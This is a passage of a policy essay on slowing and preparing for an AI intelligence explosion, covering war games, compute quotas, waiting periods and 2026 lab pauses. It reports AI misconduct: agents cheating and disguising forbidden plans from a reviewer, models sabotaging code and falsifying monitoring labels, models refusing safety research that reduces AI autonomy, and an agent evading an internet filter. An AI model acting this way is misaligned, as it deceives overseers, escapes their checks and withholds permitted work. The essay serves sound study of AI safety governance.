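American banking has had such a trigger since 1991. Congress had seen regulators give failing savings banks more time while the losses grew, so it required regulators to act when a bank's capital fell below set levels. At the lowest level, 2% of assets, they generally have 90 days to close the bank or take it over. A legal requirement like this is harder to evade than a voluntary pledge. Yet hundreds of banks failed after the 2008 crisis, at great cost to the deposit insurance fund, partly because capital falls only after loans have gone bad. A law that took effect only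 after a confirmed fivefold speed-up would have the same weakness. It would work better with an early trigger for less burdensome actions, such as handing over data at a twofold speed-up, and a later trigger for more burdensome ones.

### What war games have found

Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. In a war game, or tabletop exercise, people play leaders and respond to events as a referee reveals them. The small research group behind the scenario *AI 2027* ran about 25 before publishing it. Players represented the leading AI company, the American and Chinese governments and the AI systems themselves, among others. The group later used exercises to inform *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues), a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040.

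Intelligence Rising is better documented. Teams play governments and technology companies over several rounds, choosing what to research and whether to cooperate. In 2024 its designers, including Gruetzemacher and Shahar Avin, reviewed 43 games held over four years. Races between teams were destabilising, and good outcomes usually depended on cooperation between players with strong reasons to compete. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and the theft of AI systems repeatedly changed the course of a game.

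In a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", participants acted as senior advisers to the US president while cyberattacks disrupted essential services. They did not know at first whether a foreign state or an AI system acting alone was responsible, and their choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. RAND concluded that the government needs faster technical analysis, sturdier infrastructure, and communication channels set up before a crisis.

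AI companies run their own war games. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) describes them as preparation for a political backlash against the companies' products, which is a different purpose from protecting the public.

None of these games can show how likely a race or a catastrophe is. The designers write the rules, the players tend to be people who already care about the subject, and nobody loses real money by agreeing to stop. War games are better at exposing practical faults, such as two agencies that each think the other is in charge. They can also be very short. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a failing AI system.

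After an exercise, someone has to fix the faults it reveals. In 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. The exercise showed that officials were unsure who was in charge and that the country could not make enough protective equipment. The draft report was ready that October, and the same problems hampered the response to COVID-19 a few months later.

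### Defences that take years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that such problems can't always be left to more capable AI, because some challenges will arrive before AI that can solve them, and some opportunities to act will close early. Defences that depend on factories or on millions of separate repairs are good examples of work that can't be left until then.

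In March 2020, the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. The shortage was of factories and materials, so better designs would not have helped. Reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters last for years and cost roughly $30 each, so supplying 20 million essential workers would cost about $600 million. These masks would protect against both natural pandemics and viruses designed with AI.

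Vaccines also take much longer to test and manufacture than to design. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days, but American regulators did not authorise it until December 2020, after months of trials, and many countries waited much longer for doses. AI that designed a vaccine in an hour would have saved only a few days. Governments could save more time by paying manufacturers to keep spare production lines ready and by arranging clinical trials in advance. But spare lines are expensive to maintain, so they are harder to justify than masks if pandemics are the only reason to have them.

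Installing a software repair often takes longer than writing it. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free tool that a huge number of programs use to record events. Developers released a fix within days. The following July, a US government review board predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. To install a fix, hospitals and power companies have to find the flawed software, test the repair and sometimes take equipment out of service. AI could speed up the search and testing, but not the replacement of an old machine whose manufacturer has closed.

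In October, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a strategy to 2030 with stronger infrastructure as one of its three pillars. ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had earlier warned that AI speeds up the discovery and use of software flaws. Infrastructure operators therefore have good reason to make repairs now, whatever they think about an intelligence explosion.

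### Staff and AI tools for government

Governments need staff who can interpret a warning, because officials can't use one they don't understand. Britain set up what became its AI Security Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million, while its American counterpart received about $10 million in 2024. Wasil and colleagues want governments to recruit engineers as well as people who can analyse threats and forecast AI's abilities. An agency can't match salaries at frontier developers, but it can offer short postings and access to secret information.

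They also suggest interviewing researchers at the three to five leading developers regularly, for example monthly. A handful of staff could manage 50 interviews a month, ten at each of five companies. Interviews could reveal an acceleration before it appears in any formal report, especially if several people independently say their work has changed.

AI could help the government work faster. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If AI progress were moving at ten times its old pace, a department that still took six weeks to review a document would always be out of date. Chan and colleagues propose bringing AI systems safely into policy work. Officials could use them to compare thousands of pages of company data, look for contradictions and draft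 orders for a lawyer to check.

Relying on AI tools is risky because the companies that officials must regulate would probably supply the models. A model with harmful aims could also give bad advice about whether to pause its own successors. Agencies could reduce both risks by comparing models from different developers, running them on government computers and leaving the decisions to people. They would need to practise on routine work first, because an agency that bought its first system during an emergency would have no record of when that system makes mistakes.

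Chan and colleagues would also give AI tools to the institutions that restrain a government, and give citizens timely access to systems that help them detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. If the executive branch alone could work at the speed AI allows, legislators and courts would check its decisions long after they took effect.

### Complacency and the abuse of powers

Plans can make people feel safer than they are. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the country best prepared for an epidemic. The following year, the country's response to COVID-19 was among the worst in the rich world. The index scored laboratories, plans and expertise, but could not measure whether leaders would use them well. An AI emergency plan could create the same false confidence, and companies might cite the plan as a reason to develop AI faster. Governments can guard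 against this by running unannounced drills, publishing the failures and giving a named official a deadline to fix them.

The more serious worry is that governments will misuse the powers they prepare. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* warns that many American states define a disaster so broadly that a governor could declare an AI emergency and suspend regulations or seize property. Emergencies can also outlast their causes. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades.

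The libertarian think tank proposes setting limits on governors' emergency powers in advance. Governors would need objective findings from technical experts independent of the company involved. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would require a new vote and fresh evidence. The law would also list which powers apply to AI. Several states adopted such limits only after governors had used their powers during COVID-19. In 2021, for example, Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

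These limits answer much of the objection, because a government without a plan still has its old, broad powers and would use them in a hurry. The Cato Institute suggests that an AI attack on the power grid could justify a declaration, but an intelligence explosion might cause no visible damage until very late. The law would therefore also have to allow a declaration based on an independent finding about the speed of research. METR's study of Anthropic took almost three months from start to publication, so evaluators would already have to be inside the companies and taking measurements to produce such a finding in time.

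## Can AI labour be moved from improving AI to protecting society?

Plans and stockpiles prepare people for dangers they can foresee. An intelligence explosion would bring less familiar dangers, but it would also supply a huge AI workforce that could help deal with them. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that after an early warning, society should move as much AI labour as it can from further AI research to protecting people from later generations of AI.

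Much of that work would be alignment research, which tries to make AI systems honest and willing to do what people ask. AI systems would also repair software flaws before attackers found them, speed up the detection of new viruses and the search for treatments, and help people reason and negotiate better. They might look for terms that both the United States and China could accept, for example. Cotra compares this to the police using cars once criminals had them, though she admits the time to adapt would be unusually short. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already say they will rely more on AI for safety as AI improves.

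### A pause by degrees

Cotra thinks of a pause as a scale from 0% to 100%, measuring how much AI labour goes into making AI better and more plentiful. She expects something close to 100% by default. A society could choose a point in between by slowing AI research and using the systems it already has for protective work, which also answers the question of what people would do during a pause. It might then allow a little more progress if that would make AI much better at biological defence without making it uncontrollable.

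She expects that, without intervention, the step from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI would take about a year. She would stretch it to ten or twenty years, because one year is too short to solve problems that need several insights in sequence, or for diplomats to meet and persuade their governments. She prefers slow progress to a ten-year pause, because restarting afterwards could bring a sudden jump. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the plan in *AI 2040* also aims for roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development.

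The growth equation behind the 17-month estimate can be used to estimate roughly how much labour would have to move. If a share s of AI labour stays on capability research, progress runs at s^λ times its former pace, where λ measures how strongly the pace depends on the amount of labour. The table uses the estimated λ of 1.4, the usual upper limit of 1, and 0.5, which would apply if researchers duplicated much of one another's work.

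| Share of AI labour left on capability research | Transition lengthens by, λ = 1.4 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 20% | 9.5 times | 5 times | 2.2 times |
| 10% | 25 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |

Moving half the labour would stretch one year into less than three. To stretch it to ten, society would have to move at least four fifths of the labour, or 99% at the lowest λ. Even that might fail if experiments limit progress more than labour does, because a company could then take most of its AI workers off capability research and lose little speed. The company would also have to give up computing power that it uses for experiments.

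### How long the window would last

The proposal needs a period in which AI is good enough to transform safety research but not yet too powerful to control. Cotra thinks this period must last at least six months to a year without any slowdown, and that people must notice when it begins. If AI went from useful to superintelligent within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect its labour.

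On the 17-month path, the pace goes from doubled to tenfold in less than eight months. That is enough time for the plan only if outsiders hear about the change quickly, but they learned of Anthropic's speed-up about 13 months after it began. The need for long training runs makes a jump within days less likely. However, Cotra worries that systems brilliant at AI research but useless for anything else might spend months improving algorithms, then find one that quickly leads to a general superintelligence.

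### Can AI do safety research?

AI learns fastest where it can quickly find out whether it has succeeded. Cotra says her friends in technical safety research, which often resembles ordinary AI research, get large speed-ups from AI, while her own work on strategy and grants benefits much less. She expects moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design to lag too. She suggests addressing this partly by having AI systems that are good at AI research improve their successors' skills in these fields.

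Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives direct evidence on whether AI labour can be moved to alignment research. In its experiment, a weak model taught a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI cleverer than themselves. The aim was to close the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% in another five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on new mathematics tasks and, less well, on coding. It brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

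A larger study followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in data. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the model to a separate evaluator. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour or using the test questions, and the evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

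The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

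The comparison with people overstates the AI's advantage. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is an average of six proposals, and Claude's best method performed only 20% better than the best human one. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest using AI to search for promising methods and people to refine them.

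They also ran a small version of Cotra's idea, with a weaker model aligning a stronger one. In 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on a simulated audit, against 72% for the released model. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit.

*A3*, an earlier agent from Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), also reduced flattery and political bias with little human help. So AI can already do a useful part of alignment research, at least on failures we know how to measure. New or very rare failures have no benchmark, and some may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, making fixes for those failures slow to test. Capability research would have fewer such delays, so safety research could fall behind even if both used the same AI workers.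 Chen and colleagues also did not check whether their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### Cyber defence, medicine and negotiation

In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws on their own. The systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs and repaired 68%. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average task cost about $150. AI models have improved a great deal since then.

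A team led by James Zou at Stanford had AI agents design small antibody fragments against newer variants of the COVID-19 virus, with light human guidance. The team made 92 of the designs, and two bound to the new variants especially well. That is a promising start for a drug, but binding in a laboratory does not prove that a fragment protects people.

There is less evidence on whether AI can help people make collective decisions. In a Google DeepMind study published in 2024, groups in Britain discussed divisive political questions, and an AI system wrote statements to express their common ground. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The groups had no armies or trade secrets to protect, so the result is only weak evidence on whether AI could help rivals agree on a treaty.

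### Would AI systems do the work honestly?

The most serious objection is that AI systems with harmful aims would deliberately do protective work badly. Cotra thinks this applies to every part of the plan, although Rob Wiblin suggested to her that it mainly undermines alignment research. An AI system that might one day want to threaten people with a biological weapon has a reason to weaken biological defences. It also would not want people to reason more clearly if they might then notice its aims.

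*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 for such sabotage by having them act as research assistants in a simulated AI company, and found none. However, two of the models often refused to help with safety research, for example when it would reduce AI systems' autonomy. The models also sometimes suspected that they were being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this possibility in 36% of cases when it could reason first, so its good behaviour may not carry over to real work.

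Newer models provide more worrying evidence. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which Anthropic published that July, describes four case studies in which models from several developers misbehaved, including by sabotaging code and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 39 of 1,601 attempts involved cheating. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The study did not report any method produced by cheating as a success. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

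Even honest systems could mislead people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research has no clear test of success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. If developers train AI on human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. AI systems built from the same data may also share blind spots. Suppose that each of ten safety tests would miss a dangerous model half the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would miss it about once in 1,000 cases, but if they shared a single blind spot, all ten would miss it half the time. With a sufficiently powerful AI system, people might discover such mistakes only after putting the system to use, when it was too late to correct them.

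Cotra calls misaligned AI a huge obstacle, but her plan doesn't assume the systems are trustworthy at the start. She is fairly optimistic that people can get useful work out of early systems by checking them closely, because they would not yet be superintelligent. Checking everything would slow the work, while checking too little would give AI the power to take over. If the systems turned out to help only with capability research, she would want this made public in the hope of building support for a slowdown. People would then have to do the protective work without AI.

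Her reply is convincing for work that people can test. An engineer can confirm that a software flaw exists by exploiting it, although the repair might hide a new flaw, and doctors can run a trial of a drug. Her reply is much less convincing for deciding whether the next model is safe, where Bowkis and colleagues expect the most dangerous errors. Developers could start by giving AI the testable work and leave that decision to people for as long as possible.

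### Access for people outside the companies

Universities, charities and governments would need access to the best models and enough chips to run them. Cotra expects that they could still buy both at the start of an explosion, because the leading companies would probably be about a month apart in capability and under pressure to sell. She is much less sure that they could do so later. A company far ahead might keep its best model to itself, or charge customers as much as the computing power would be worth to it for training a successor.

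Her concern follows from accelerating growth, which makes the same lead in time worth more as progress speeds up. On the 17-month path, a one-month lead means software about 15% better than a rival's at the start, but more than three times as good by the end. Outsiders would therefore do better to sign contracts for access early, before the leader is strong enough to refuse.

### Why companies might not redirect their AI

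Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies don't put enough effort into it. A company might have the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers and assign only 100 of them to safety. That could still be more safety researchers than it had ever employed, so it could truthfully advertise an increase. But in the growth equation, moving 100 of the 100,000 workers off capability research lengthens the 17 months by less than a day.

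No company has said what share of its AI labour it would redirect, according to Wiblin. OpenAI made a related promise in July 2023, pledging 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. The team broke up within a year, and Jan Leike, one of its leaders, said on leaving that it had struggled to get enough compute.

A company that moved half of its AI labour to safety would fall behind any rival that did not. It could earn more by using that labour to make products, since few customers pay for biological defence, and a leader who wanted power might prefer to build an overwhelming lead. Large organisations are also slow to make sudden changes. Cotra would like companies to steadily raise the share of computing power they devote to safety as AI improves, so that they have less to change in an emergency.

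Wiblin suggested a contract in which every company devotes half of its compute to safety, so that none falls behind the others. Cotra expects this to run into antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. A safety agreement would have a better purpose, but it too would limit competition in research. The government can grant exceptions, however. During COVID-19 it used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate with some protection from antitrust suits. Officials could draft a similar arrangement for AI developers now.

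### A legal quota

A law could require every company to devote a fixed share of its compute to safety, so that no company would be at a disadvantage for doing so alone. Legislators would first have to define safety work. Training models on human ratings began largely as safety research, then helped to turn language models into popular products. A company could label such work as safety to meet its quota. The exemption for safety work in Anthropic's proposed waiting period has the same problem. Cotra doubts that regulators have the expertise to question every research team about its work.

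Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026) add a detailed method in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log every job on its chips, including the type of work, the user and the model, and classify it as capability research or something else. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, auditors could enforce a quota of 50% but not one of 5%, because the error would be larger than the quota.

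In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and customers get 51%. If compute affected progress the way labour is assumed to in the table, a transition that would otherwise take one year would take about two to five. Limiting capability research slows progress but does not guarantee any protective work, because a company could give all the freed compute to customers.

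Moving compute from customers to safety research might work almost as well as cutting capability research too. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who limits both how much service customers lose and how long any advance can be delayed. If developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, early safety research using customers' compute lowers that to 51%. The best rule Gan tested, which also cuts capability research, does less than one percentage point better. Because the model limits delay, it cannot show what stretching the transition to ten years would achieve. Gan also finds little downside to committing a share of compute to safety research before anyone knows how well it will work, unless the research also advances capability.

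Such a quota does not seem close to becoming law. As summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft federal bill would require testing, reporting and outside evaluation but would set no minimum share of compute for safety. In a forum post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (2026), ptd suggests starting with a promise tied to the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% comes from the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost spent on safety, and ptd admits that it would not be enough.

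### Paying for protection

Governments could also buy AI labour. The agents in Anthropic's first experiment cost about $22 an hour, including the computing power for training. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 45 million hours, or 23,000 working years. That is a lot of research by today's standards, but only about 0.1% of the 20 million researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI could run once AI research is fully automated. Public purchases would therefore add far less than AI companies would by changing how they use their own AI.

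California's SB 53 also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute. Publicly owned chips would protect researchers from a sudden rise in prices, but they would be much less useful without an agreement to run the latest models on them.

Prizes avoid the need to define safety work, because the sponsor pays only for a result. DARPA awarded $8.5 million to the top three teams in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. An advance market commitment works on a larger scale by promising to buy a product that meets a set standard. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines, which had reached more than 150 million children by 2020. A similar promise for software repairs or antiviral drugs would give AI companies a commercial reason to redirect some of their AI labour. Such a promise would be much harder to write for alignment,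 because nobody can yet specify a test that proves a powerful AI system is safe.

Philanthropists can, in principle, move faster than legislatures. Cotra made her proposal while advising Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. The funder was spending more than 80% of its grant money on people's salaries, and she suggested that it might one day spend most of that money on AI labour instead, with billions of dollars ready for the start of an explosion. To guard against rising prices, it could own chips and rent them out until then, or hold shares in companies such as Nvidia, whose value would probably rise too.

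A grant at Open Philanthropy could pass through as many as four layers of approval, which would make it hard to spend $1 billion in a few weeks. Wiblin imagined a donor hesitating for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. There may be less time to prepare than Cotra expected. In March 2026 she wrote that she had underestimated AI again, because her predictions from January were already starting to come true, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026). A foundation could decide now what evidence would lead it to release its money, and first fund a small trial to see which protective work AI does well.

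## Can AI-driven research be slowed without stopping AI development?

A government could slow an intelligence explosion by making developers wait before they use each new model to help build the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such a law on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He is convinced that companies need to slow down, but he rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI would be great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

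### Amodei's waiting period

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) quotes the main passages of Amodei's proposal to attack them. Amodei describes a spectrum of ways to use AI in AI development. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters data or makes their chips do arithmetic more efficiently. At the other end, an AI system would build its successor, which would build its own successor, with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei calls this "full" recursive self-improvement. He writes that AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should try.

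He proposes a waiting period as a middle course between these extremes. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. It will still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed internal use is safe, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei calls the trial an experiment and says the period may get longer.

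The pledge binds only Anthropic. If the company sold a new model within the 14 days, a rival could use it for AI research before Anthropic did. The proposed law would close this gap because it restricts what frontier developers may do with a model, no matter who trained it.

Amodei wants people to study the new model during the wait, before it helps build another. Two weeks is a short time for that. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took 78 days, which would fit in a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Evaluators who already work inside a company could move faster, but faults that are slow to appear would still take time to find and explain.

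### What a wait would do to an explosion

If every model had to wait 14 days before it could help build the next, there could be at most 26 generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. These limits assume that building a model takes no time. If it takes three months, a 90-day wait cuts the number of generations from four a year to two. If automation had shortened the work to a week, the same wait would cut the number from 52 to fewer than four. The rule therefore slows fast progress much more than ordinary progress, without anyone having to decide whether an explosion has begun.

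This makes a wait easier to justify on weak evidence. Suppose a company's research goes 20% faster with a new model than with the previous one. Keeping the new model out of research for 14 days then sets the company back a little over two days, and keeping it out for 90 days sets it back 15. If research were fully automated, a model half as good as the newest one would do research at 38% of the newest model's pace, according to the growth equation behind the 17-month estimate. A 14-day wait would then set the company back about nine days, and a 90-day wait about 56.

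The next table applies the wait to the whole 17-month path, assuming each doubling of software quality arrives as a new model. The path then includes eight waits before the ninth doubling is complete.

| Waiting period | Time for nine doublings if research stops during each wait | Time for nine doublings if older models carry on | Length of the ninth doubling if older models carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
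| None | 17 months | 17 months | 16 days |
| 14 days | 21 months | 20 months | 24 days |
| 60 days | 33 months | 27 months | 45 days |
| 90 days | 41 months | 31 months | 56 days |

The third column is more realistic, because neither Amodei's law nor Anthropic's trial would stop older models from doing research. A 90-day wait would still nearly double the length of the path, and most of the extra time would come near the end, when society would need it most. Progress during the ninth doubling would be about 2.4 times as fast as at the start, instead of nearly nine times. A 14-day wait would add only two to four months in total.

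Häggström reaches a similar figure with a simpler calculation. He supposes that AI needs six more generations to get beyond human control, so six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. By the same reasoning, the legal version would add 12 to 18 months. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Based on the figures in the table, a 14-day wait is more like slowing to between 74 and 80 km/h, and a 90-day wait to between 38 and 51. This difference probably wouldn't change Häggström's view, because he thinks a driver who cannot see the edge should stop.

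Longer waits also delay the benefits of AI. Waits of 90 days would delay the ninth doubling by 13 to 24 months. If the AI it produced would have prevented every death in that time, the waits would need to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than would die because of the delay. If no explosion is coming, the waits cause much less delay, so a smaller reduction would be enough.

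### How developers could get around it

A waiting period between generations of AI software limits how many generations there can be in a year, but not how much each one improves on the last. With four generations a year, software that doubled in quality each generation would be 16 times better after a year. If each generation were ten times better than the last, the software would be 10,000 times better.

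A company could respond to the rule by making each new model a larger improvement over the last, which would bring the bigger jumps that Ord warns about. If each model included three doublings, the company would face two waits on the 17-month path instead of eight, but it would go longer without a better model's help. Staff could also spend the wait preparing experiments for the new model to run on the day it became available, which would recover part of the lost progress all at once.

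The proposed wait applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a model retrained daily could improve in steps too small to trigger it. The same could happen with the disclosure rules that Kwon and Casper studied. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that completed the full wait, instead of with the previous day's version, but it would need a reliable way to measure capability.

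### Limits on the rate of progress

A limit on how much a company's best model may improve in a given period would also control the size of each step. If developers had to keep to the starting pace of the 17-month path, one doubling every 4.5 months, nine doublings would take just over 40 months, about as long as they would with a 90-day wait and no research in between. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up, but he did not say how much slower.

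A limit on the rate of progress needs a much better measure of capability than a waiting period does, because someone has to judge how far each model has advanced. Benchmarks saturate, and a developer close to the limit would have a reason to make its model look weaker. Training can also produce a more capable model than anyone expected. If it exceeded the limit, the developer would have to leave it unused until the limit had risen far enough, even though its staff would already know how to build it.

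OpenAI has suggested using perplexity to help slow AI-driven research without stopping AI development. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure about the next word of a text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. Developers can predict this kind of score before a large training run. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes forecasting the model's final prediction error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. A regulator could therefore reject a training plan because of its predicted score before the training began.

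Perplexity is also an incomplete measure. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. A limit based only on perplexity might push companies towards improvements that perplexity doesn't measure.

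### Safety conditions and narrower stops

A law could require a company to meet safety conditions, rather than wait a fixed length of time, before it used a new model more widely. A small team might test the model first, and hundreds of researchers would get access only after the company had shown that it could detect misbehaviour and protect the weights. Several of Amodei's other proposals work this way. He would require risk assessments before a company trains a frontier model or starts using it internally, and let the authorities block training or use that fell short of a safety standard. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has already postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

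Such conditions cause little delay when safety work is ahead of schedule, and they can hold back a dangerous model for as long as necessary. But a company under pressure might rush the tests and conclude that its model passed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports mandatory risk reports but can't see how to write the requirement so that a determined company couldn't game it. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate one as its actual policy. A minimum wait and a set of conditions would work better together, because a company could then neither rush the tests nor simply wait for the period to end.

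A company or regulator could also suspend only the most worrying research. In an intelligence explosion, the obvious candidate would be research in which AI agents propose, run and judge experiments without a person reviewing the results. Staff could still use AI as an assistant, and customers would notice nothing. This is a good emergency measure because a company can carry it out within hours. It would be less effective as a permanent rule, since managers could comply by adding a reviewer who approved everything.

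### Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI system could slip out of human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they propose that AI developers agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become, and raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also propose that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman would base the test for the first threshold on monitorability, meaning how well people can oversee what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

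Unlike a waiting period, these limits would let research go as fast as companies liked until it reached the first threshold. Research would then stop until developers proved that their safeguards worked, which could take a day or years. On the 17-month path, a threshold after the sixth doubling would have no effect for 15 months, then stop progress just before the fastest part, which might be the best time to stop it. But if the threshold were set one doubling too late, less than a month of extra progress could carry AI past the point where people could still oversee it.

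The essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if they didn't. Diario TI also notes that the essay gives governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants public authorities to enforce the rules. Perplexity alone also cannot show how much smarter than people a model is. In a 2022 experiment, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were already worse at predicting the next word than a small version of the 2020 model GPT-3.

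Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the passage in full. A promise from OpenAI's two most senior leaders has some value, because journalists and employees can hold them to it. But it would not slow anything until the company named a threshold and an outside body to judge whether its models had reached it.

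### What companies paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted research in 2026, which gives some evidence of what a developer can stop and at what price.

| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | Who could confirm it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | OpenAI | Not public |
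| Anthropic, August | Its higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic | Not public |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | OpenAI | A "real competitive cost", with no figure |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic, with some support from its share prospectus | Part of a lead of at most a few months |

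OpenAI's two-week pause in August came after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios reported the pause that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and OpenAI gave the date for the larger run in *Path to Astra*. According to the Press Trust of India, the September pause began after an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Both pauses were responses to accidents, but an intelligence explosion might begin without one.

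*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments in August. A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model learns by trial and error. Because Anthropic suspended only the riskier ones, it could continue the rest of its training, which makes this the closest real example of a narrow stop. Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

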